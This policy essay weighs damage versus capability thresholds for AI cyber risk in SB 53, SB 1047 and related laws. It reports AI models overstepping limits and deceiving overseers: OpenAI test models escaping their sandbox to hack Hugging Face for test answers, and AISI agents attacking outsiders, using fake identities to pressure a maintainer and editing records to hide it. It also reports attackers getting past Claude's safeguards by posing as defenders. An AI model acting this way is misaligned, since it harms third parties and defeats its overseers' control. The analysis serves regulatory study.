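BusinessCloud reports that lost manufacturing output made up more than half of the estimated loss. The Centre's estimate also includes incident response, rebuilt IT systems and interrupted business at suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Property damage would have to make up about 40 percent of the estimate to exceed $1 billion, which is hard to believe given how much of the total is lost output and suppliers' lost business.

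#### Is a stopped factory a lost one?

Cars that Jaguar Land Rover never built were not property that anyone lost. The better argument for counting the halted production is that the company could not use plants it owned, and losing the use of property is arguably a way of losing it. Standard American liability insurance treats the loss of use of undamaged property as property damage because the policies define the term that way. California's legislature did not include that wording.

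California's Supreme Court read similar language narrowly in *Another Planet Entertainment v. Vigilant Insurance* (2024), a case about entertainment venues that closed during the pandemic. The insurance policy covered only "direct physical" loss or damage. SB 53 uses neither adjective and covers intangible property, so the case only modestly supports the narrow reading of SB 53.

Encrypted files are harder to classify. A company locked out of its parts database for three weeks has lost something it owns, even if it later recovers every file, but SB 53 has no rule for valuing that loss. If the loss is valued at the income the company could not earn without the database, the narrow reading no longer holds, and both the Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover incidents are well above the threshold.

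### Deaths from delayed care

The Change Healthcare attack is the obvious candidate for meeting SB 53's casualty threshold, since 74 percent of hospitals surveyed by the American Hospital Association reported that it directly affected patient care.

Even a single death is difficult to attribute to a cyberattack. In 2020, after ransomware disrupted a hospital in Düsseldorf, an ambulance took a gravely ill woman to another city, where she died. Prosecutors concluded they could not show the delay had killed her. By contrast, in 2025 a London hospital trust named a long wait for a blood test result, following a ransomware attack on the pathology company Synnovis, as one of the factors that contributed to a patient's death.

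Researchers can instead compare death rates. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That range includes SB 53's figure of 50, but it is a total for many attacks over six years, and the act's figure applies to a single incident.

A single outage at a company like Change could affect so many patients that it could kill more than 50 people without anyone being able to detect the extra deaths. Suppose a million patients are in the affected hospitals during the outage and 2.5 percent of them, or 25,000, would ordinarily die. Chance alone could move that number by about 300 in either direction, so no one could tell from the total that the outage had caused 60 extra deaths.

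Because SB 53 defines a risk, a developer can reasonably include statistical deaths when it estimates what an attack might do. Anyone trying to prove afterwards that an attack had met the threshold would need much better evidence.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests and split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate.

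Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and using an exploit, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for two to six hours, and the operator took five to twenty minutes to decide what to keep.

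Ten minutes of oversight is brief, but it determined whether an attack went ahead, so it is hard to call it "no meaningful" oversight. SB 53's conduct clause therefore probably doesn't cover the campaign as a whole, though it might cover the hours between approvals if a court assessed each stage separately.

Anthropic gives no figure for the loss, and espionage losses don't fit the statute well anyway. A company still has its designs after a spy copies them, though it may have lost their secrecy. Because a trade secret is intangible property, the theft of a very valuable one could in theory count. The act, as reproduced by AGORA, lists theft among its crimes, which slightly supports this reading. The reading is harder to apply to a stolen diplomatic cable, which has no market price even if its theft does great damage.

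Anthropic's cyber threshold at the time covered "destructive" attacks, so it arguably didn't cover spying either. OpenAI's High level fits better because the automation removed a bottleneck to scaling. The group relied mostly on standard open-source tools, and the automation let it run many intrusions at once. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. This counts against placing the campaign above an autonomy threshold.

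### Hugging Face, July 2026

The Hugging Face incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) had reduced the models' refusals and given them no direct internet access, only a proxy for installing software packages. The models found a zero-day in the proxy, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, might have the test's answers. They then used stolen credentials and zero-days to run code on Hugging Face's servers and took the answers from its production database.

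The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, though it was still checking for effects on customers and partners. Neither company's account gives a dollar loss, and neither suggests property damage on the scale SB 53 requires.

The case meets every condition in SB 53 except the amount of damage. Nobody directed the attack, and the models also evaded their developer's control, which the statute lists separately.

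The incident also fits a high capability threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, at High. Yet the models found zero-days in real systems and, given only the goal of solving a test, devised and carried out an attack on another company, which is close to the second alternative in OpenAI's Critical level. However, a more capable research prototype also took part, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two models' contributions, so the incident doesn't prove that Sol belonged at Critical.

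OpenAI had never planned to release the prototype and deactivated it after the incident, so a threshold that applied only at release would never have covered the most capable model in the case.

### The AISI test, July 2026

Between July 25 and 28, agents in an AISI test attacked people and organisations outside the institute. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in one run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

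In the worst sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected a file was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

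AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so the loss under SB 53 is zero. The conduct probably qualifies, since nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so unlike the OpenAI models, they did not escape.

A failed attack is weak evidence of capability. The more worrying finding is that a model attacked strangers without anyone asking it to, and no threshold in the companies' cyber sections measures that. AISI is cautious about this finding because faulty instructions made the task look impossible in some runs, and because it could not tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

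This attempt used the same kind of route as NotPetya, through software that other people would install and trust. It did almost no damage, partly because one maintainer said no, whereas NotPetya did about $10 billion in damage.

### A hundred companies for $5,000

Starting on September 25, 2026, a hacker sent AI agents against more than 1,200 websites and left them to work. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the equipment makers Deere and Cummins. The hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek models and Anthropic's Claude Code, or about $50 per breach, which doesn't measure what the victims lost.

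IBM (2026) put the average cost of an AI-enabled breach at $6 million, about $1 million more than the average for all breaches. As a rough estimate, 100 breaches at that average would cost $600 million, and the hacker would have needed 167 to exceed $1 billion. The real total may be far lower, since getting into a website can expose very little. In any case, 100 break-ins over several weeks may count as 100 separate incidents of $6 million each.

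The conduct clause fits well because the hacker did nothing after starting the agents. However, the models behind one or both of the tools may fall below SB 53's compute threshold.

The agents succeeded against about 8 percent of their targets, far below the 50 percent success rate in METR's example tier. The two rates measure different tasks, but the low rate was enough because the hacker had a long list of websites to target.

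### What damage thresholds miss

None of these four AI cases has a published loss near $1 billion. This is only limited reassurance, since loss estimates take time (Jaguar Land Rover's came out about two months after the attack) and some of the harm will never be measured in dollars.

Military espionage is the clearest example. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that used Claude to build and operate its hacking tools. The group stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. If the stolen software helps Russia shoot down Ukrainian drones, estimates of the theft's financial damage won't include those losses.

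The single-incident rule also excludes small losses. The same report describes an affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In October, another autonomous attack hit the coding platform OpenCode and affected 1.4 percent of its users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700, according to Forlini. IBM attributes one in four malicious breaches to attackers who used AI. Total losses from such attacks could be very large without any single attack approaching the threshold.

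Lowering the dollar figure would cover some of those attacks but not the near misses. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, names the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of AI evading human control. Its reporting duty has damage thresholds of 10 deaths or $100 million, much lower than those in SB 53, and also covers loss of control. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the duty applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face intrusion began in a structured test, so the bill would not have required a report of its own example. The draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which may explain the mismatch.

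### What capability thresholds miss

Change Healthcare's attackers caused a loss of more than $3 billion with a stolen password. Simple methods are still common. Social engineering and contractors' accounts recur in Reuters' running tally of 2026 attacks on American companies, according to The Next Web's *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production*. The shift toward stopping production also makes it more important that SB 53 does not mention lost income.

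Supporters of capability thresholds can rightly say that a law about AI has no reason to cover the Change Healthcare attack, since the criminals needed no model and restricting models would not have stopped them. This argument is weaker for future attacks, because a model that adds nothing to a criminal's skill may still let the criminal try a thousand stolen passwords at a thousand companies. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that orchestration, no longer technical skill, separated high-risk from low-risk users. Attacker tiers based on skill would therefore classify those users by the wrong trait.

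The models criminals use can be a company's less capable ones. Anthropic's 2026 cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on the more capable Fable or Mythos, but that may only be because those two models have stronger safeguards.

#### Skills that defenders use

A capability threshold can also restrict a skill that does more good than harm, and finding zero-days is the most likely example. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, describes two early successes in finding them with AI. Google's Big Sleep agent found roughly 20 in widely used open-source software, and researchers at Berkeley found 15. Both groups were looking for flaws to report.

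By contrast, the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report gained a great deal from phishing, stolen credentials and the automation of routine work. Anthropic considers attackers' growing speed and reach across a whole operation a more pronounced risk than mass-produced exploits. The comparison between defenders and attackers is biased, though, because defenders announce the zero-days they find and attackers hide theirs. It supports the view that defenders make heavy use of the ability to find zero-days, but it can't establish the ratio of their use to attackers' use.

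While OpenAI's models were attacking Hugging Face with their refusals reduced, the company asked a closed model for help with its defence, but the model's safeguards made it refuse. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Forlini. After the attack, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders. That fixes the problem for only one company, and a small hospital is unlikely to have applied before being attacked.

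### How much eight cases can support

A single incident can disprove a universal claim. A $3 billion loss from a stolen password shows that a model need not cross a high capability threshold to be useful in a very costly attack. The size of a loss can also be a poor guide to what a model did, since one attack escaped its developer's control but did little measurable damage.

These incidents can't show how often either kind of threshold fails. The four older attacks are famous because they were so disruptive, and a random sample of ransomware cases would contain far fewer large losses. The newer cases came to light because an AI company, a victim or a researcher noticed them and chose to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse, and it can observe misuse only of its own models.

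Even a random sample of four AI attacks would provide little evidence about rare events. If none of the four cost more than $1 billion, the share of all AI attacks that do could still be as high as 53 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The evidence that the share is lower comes from the much larger record of ordinary cybercrime.

In the table, the conduct column for the first four incidents supposes that a model had taken part in the attack.

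| Incident | Loss and its kind | Large enough for SB 53? | Would the conduct clause apply? | Capability line implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion; wiped systems and lost business | Probably | Only if the model ran the attack alone, and not if it wrote the worm for people to release | Help with highly destructive attacks; no zero-day exploit |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | $4.4 million ransom and tens of millions in repairs; wider disruption uncertain | No | Only if the model ran the attack alone | None |
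| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion for the parent company; response costs and lost business | Unclear; depends on the kind of loss | Only if the model ran the attack alone | None |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion; mostly lost output | Probably not, unless lost income counts | Only if the model ran the attack alone | Not established |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No figure; copied data | No evidence of it | Probably not, because people approved key steps | Automation that removes a bottleneck, as in OpenAI's High |
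| Hugging Face, 2026 | No figure; internal data and credentials | No evidence of it | Yes, and the models also evaded control | Close to OpenAI's Critical |
| AISI test, 2026 | No real-world harm found | No | Probably | Little evidence, because the main attack failed |
| Break-ins at about 100 companies, 2026 | No total; $600 million at IBM's average | Probably not | Yes, if a frontier model was involved | Autonomous break-ins, with about 8 percent success |

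## Which definition suits which legal duty

A law can use a threshold to decide which developers it covers, require precautions before a release, require a report after an incident, help settle who pays for a loss, or let the state stop a release. These uses require evidence at different times. A court awarding damages can wait two years for accountants to add up the loss, but an agency may have only days to decide whether to stop a release.

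### Who is covered

Some duties start before a developer trains a model, so the developer needs to know by then whether the law applies. No damage has occurred yet, so a damage threshold would not help. A capability threshold would be circular, since the developer would have to test a model to find out whether the law required it to test the model. The state laws instead use computing power and revenue, which a company can read from its training plans and accounts.

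The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar figure. As computing became cheaper, a developer might have trained an equally capable model for $60 million and fallen outside the law.

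Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of recommendations mainly for the US federal government, proposes a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure. The developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year and has sold nothing, which SB 53 would not count as a large developer. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, because dangerous models may come to need less computing power. Such a threshold could avoid the circularity if compute or spending still determined who had to run the tests.

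### Precautions before release

SB 1047 based its main duty on damage. Developers had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they could not release a model if such a risk remained. Before release, they had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. This was a capability assessment, but the bill didn't specify which capabilities were too dangerous.

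Many critics thought the bill's "reasonable care" standard was too vague. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a long online defence of the bill, thezvi replied that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and had replaced a stricter one, "reasonable assurance". Courts apply the standard to surgeons and bridge builders. But they have many earlier cases about surgery and almost none about frontier models, so a developer might have learned what counted as reasonable only by losing a lawsuit.

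The bill listed four factors for judging care: the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk. The comparison with similar developers would have helped a court only if some of them were careful. A published capability threshold could have partly made up for the lack of a careful developer to compare against, for example by stating that a model able to find and exploit zero-days in a hardened operating system needs account monitoring and a staged release.

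Other critics said the bill would end the release of open-weight models, because anyone can retrain such a model to do harm. thezvi answered that the original developer would have been liable for harm from a modified model only if the harm resulted from the developer's failure to take reasonable care and the attacker could not have caused it by other means. This is a good answer for a model that adds little to existing tools. For one that adds a lot, thezvi accepted that the bill might prevent an open release and thought it should.

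thezvi made a similar argument about innovation, that the bill would substantially slow only those releases that were incompatible with reasonable care. That underestimates the effect of an unclear standard. A cautious company will also hold back some models that a court would have allowed, because it can't tell in advance where the court would draw the line.

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, June 2026) instead defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This can require less than reasonable care does. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion attack from 3 percent to 1 percent. It would reduce expected losses by $40 million a year, so a developer that left it out would probably be negligent.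 But if the model brings $500 million a year in benefits, these outweigh the $60 million expected yearly loss even without the safeguard, so the draft's definition would seem not to require it.

### Reporting incidents

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA lists four kinds, and three of them require that harm has already occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

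The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms, including a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition also applies only after harm has occurred, but a single death is enough to meet it, and it sets no dollar figure.

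| Rule | Theft of a model's weights | Loss of control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Reportable if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable on the same condition | 72 hours |
| SB 53 | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| Amended RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours |
| Anthropic's proposal | Reportable without any injury | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | 15 days |
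| EU AI Act | Reportable if it leads to a listed harm | Reportable if it leads to a listed harm | Without undue delay |

Under SB 53, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt, possibly a year after the theft. Anthropic's proposal drops this requirement of harm for stolen weights but not for loss of control. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but the state kept California's definition, so developers will report the same few events sooner.

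SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which for property damage presumably means a loss above $1 billion. If investigators need two months to estimate the loss from a large cyberattack, as they did for Jaguar Land Rover, a developer can plausibly say that it discovered nothing reportable until then. A separate 24-hour rule covers imminent risks of death or serious injury, but it also applies only to critical safety incidents.

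Whether a law would have required a report of the Hugging Face intrusion depends on how it defines a safety incident. SB 53 may well not have required one, because nobody was injured, there is no evidence of a billion-dollar loss, and exploiting a flaw in a proxy isn't obviously the same as deceiving a developer. SB 1047 probably would have required one, because its definition included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, provided that the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

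SB 1047's definition suits reporting better. Regulators collect reports partly to learn from events that could have been much worse, and a definition that requires injury excludes most of these. The drawbacks are more paperwork and some disputes about what "demonstrably" means. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, and under the present definition it may contain very little.

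### Who pays for a loss

Courts already measure damage in liability cases, and they don't need a minimum amount. A clinic that loses $40,000 can sue, and so can an insurer that loses $4 billion. A $1 billion threshold for liability would be odd, because a developer would owe nothing for a loss of $990 million and the full amount for a slightly larger one.

SB 1047 avoided this. Its largest fines applied to violations that caused death, bodily harm, theft or harm to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A violation that led to one injury could qualify, although thezvi suggests in a short summary that only critical harm would. The fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $150 million, the maximum fine would be $15 million for the first violation and $45 million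 for later ones. The state could also seek damages.

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, regardless of the size of the loss. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not make developers liable for downstream misuse. A developer that follows its published framework owes nothing under the act even if its model contributes to a $3 billion attack. Victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which does not always cover lost income. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a large gas leak could not recover lost income from the gas company when they had suffered no injury or property damage. Pharmacies that lost sales while a cyberattack kept a billing company offline might face the same obstacle.

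Causation is usually harder to prove than the amount of damage. Read literally, SB 1047's "materially enabled" and SB 53's "materially contribute" refer to what the model did in the attack. thezvi read "materially enable" more strictly, as requiring something the hacker could not have done by other means. The bill doesn't say this explicitly, but a court might well reach the same result. California's standard jury instruction on causation includes an optional sentence under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. At trial, a court can therefore still make the comparison that legislators removed from SB 1047 in June 2024.

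If a model raises a group's chance of success from p to q, and every attack that would have succeeded without it still does, then the chance that a given successful attack depended on the model is 1 − p/q. For the invented attackers used earlier to estimate losses, that chance is 90 percent for the novices, whose success rate rose from 0.1 to 1 percent; 50 percent for the criminal groups, whose rate rose from 5 to 10 percent; and about 9 percent for the states, whose rate rose from 50 to 55 percent.

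A civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not (above 50 percent). On these statistics alone, only the novices' victims would succeed, yet novices accounted for $18 million of the added yearly losses, compared with $600 million for criminals and states. Liability would therefore give developers the least incentive to prevent the attacks that added most of the damage, so it can't replace precautions before release.

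Better evidence about a particular attack could change the outcome. If a gang's messages showed that it had failed for six weeks before the model found a way in, a jury could set the averages aside. SB 1047 would have helped provide such evidence by requiring reasonable care to ensure that a model's actions could be reliably attributed to that model. California's AB 316 prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that the system did not cause the harm at all.

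### Blocking a release

SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a release. SB 1047 would have prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. A judge would have had to decide, perhaps within days, how likely the release was to cause a $500 million loss.

Anthropic's proposal would give most of that work to outside evaluators. It keeps a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's but organises the assessments around four categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen any of the other three. The developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would have access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models, and would publish its own view of the risk in each category.

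In one version of the proposal, a government agency could act only if documents were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the models were found to pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with their safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent overreach, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court and might not be allowed to rely on its own assessment of the risk. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary measure that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

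This is a better basis for blocking a model than a damage forecast alone, because the evaluator starts from what the model can do. It is also better than a capability threshold alone, because the decision takes safeguards into account and a model that can find zero-days isn't blocked automatically.

But evaluators may disagree about what counts as "significant". One might consider a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack significant, while another sets the line at 5 percent. If both estimate the chance at 2 percent, only the first evaluator's finding allows the agency to act. An agency that can't substitute its own judgment has to accept the finding of whichever evaluator it gets. Anthropic would also be subject to these rules, and it has an obvious interest in limiting the agency's discretion.

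Copying all of SB 53's definition, including its condition about human oversight, could also cause trouble. An evaluator might find that a model greatly helps human hackers, and the developer could then argue that such harm isn't legally catastrophic. Congress could avoid this by adopting SB 53's damage thresholds without its list of conduct.

### What the federal government used in 2026

The federal government took three main steps in 2026, and none put a dollar figure or a death toll on a catastrophic cyberattack.

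The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, uses a capability threshold. It directs officials to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the designation. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It also contemplates giving operators such as rural hospitals and community banks access to covered models for defence.

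The advantage of a classified benchmark is that developers can't train their models on its questions. But nobody outside the process can tell whether the threshold concerns novices, experts or autonomous attacks. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the President to publish the voluntary framework built on the order.

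On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate those users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The second ground depends on who might receive the model, so it is neither a damage threshold nor a capability threshold.

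Even so, capability seems to have prompted the order. Mayer Brown cites public reports that a US company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards that gave access to the models' ability to find zero-days and write exploits. But the government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted, so other developers could not learn from it what level of capability would lead to the same treatment.

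Two weeks later the department exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In its second letter, the department said it had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The remaining controls ended on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

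For 18 days, the United States restricted two commercial models without publishing a damage threshold or a capability threshold. The order may have been justified, since a working bypass on a model that writes exploits is a serious danger. But developers can't prepare for a rule that hasn't been published. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical parameters for the models that concern it, which would amount to a capability threshold.

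The third measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments are voluntary and concern internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They cover how a company checks its work but set no threshold for cyber capability or damage. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as "police yourselves". An auditor working under them would probably have to use each company's own thresholds. That could change, because the White House was considering binding rules (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

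### Combining the two kinds of threshold

A law can use damage to define what it protects people from, capabilities to decide when duties begin, and incidents to check whether it chose the right capabilities. SB 53 outlines the first two parts by requiring developers to set capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it lacks a good way to correct those thresholds.

In a combined law, the legislature would set the harm threshold and say which losses count towards it. It would leave out SB 53's condition about autonomy, which narrows every duty that depends on the definition. An agency would then set minimum capability triggers, such as a model completing an attack on a hardened network on its own or giving novices a specified amount of uplift. Each trigger would come with a written explanation of how that capability could lead to the harm. A model that crossed a trigger would need particular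 safeguards, and its developer would have to report thefts, escapes and serious attacks regardless of how much harm they caused.

The agency would use the reports to test the explanation. Suppose that in one year developers report 30 serious intrusions involving models below the triggers and 10 involving models above them. If the weaker models ran 900 million agent sessions and the stronger ones 50 million, there was one intrusion per 30 million sessions with the weaker models and one per 5 million with the stronger ones. The stronger models would then be six times as likely to be involved in an intrusion per session, even with better safeguards, so the higher count below the triggers would not show that the triggers are badly placed. But if 25 of those 30 intrusions came from agents trying stolen passwords at thousands of companies, the agency should add a trigger for that ability too.

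New York is closer than California to having a regulator set minimum triggers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the amended RAISE Act lets the Department of Financial Services make rules "as needed" and requires yearly reports, starting in 2028, that include any recommended changes to the law. California's act gives its agency no such broad power. It is uncertain whether New York could use its rules to impose minimum triggers, because the act leaves the thresholds to developers.

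#### Objections to the design

Developers would still know far more than the agency about their models, and at first they might in effect write the triggers themselves. A company could propose a trigger just above what its next model can do. Anthropic's proposal would partly address this by requiring the evaluator to say publicly whether it disagrees with the company's main claims about risk. Public disagreement won't influence a company that doesn't mind the embarrassment, so the agency has to set the minimum triggers.

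Companies can also game the tests by training on the questions or by making little effort to bring out a model's abilities. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests, which SB 1047 would have let them do. An agency could publish each set of questions once it had replaced them. Treating an inconclusive result as a crossed threshold removes much of the reward for making little effort. A company might also look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

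Capability triggers go out of date faster than damage figures, which need only an inflation adjustment. At the growth rate Lyptus Research estimated, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete more than quadruples in a year. Anthropic recommends reviewing at least once a year which developers the rules cover, but a year is too long to wait between reviews of cyber triggers. The legislature could keep control of the damage figure and let the agency revise the triggers whenever a new class of model appears, subject to court review.

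All of this requires people who can judge a hacking test, and few regulators employ them. New York's act makes large developers each pay a proportional share of its new oversight office's operating costs. If the office cost $20 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.4 percent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". Hiring will be harder than raising the money, since those companies are competing for the same specialists. Anthropic proposes using licensed outside evaluators with pooled funding until governments can do the work, and Britain's government has already built a team that can, AISI. Without such a team, an agency that hears about a bypassed safeguard has to take the informant's word or wait for the developer's reply.
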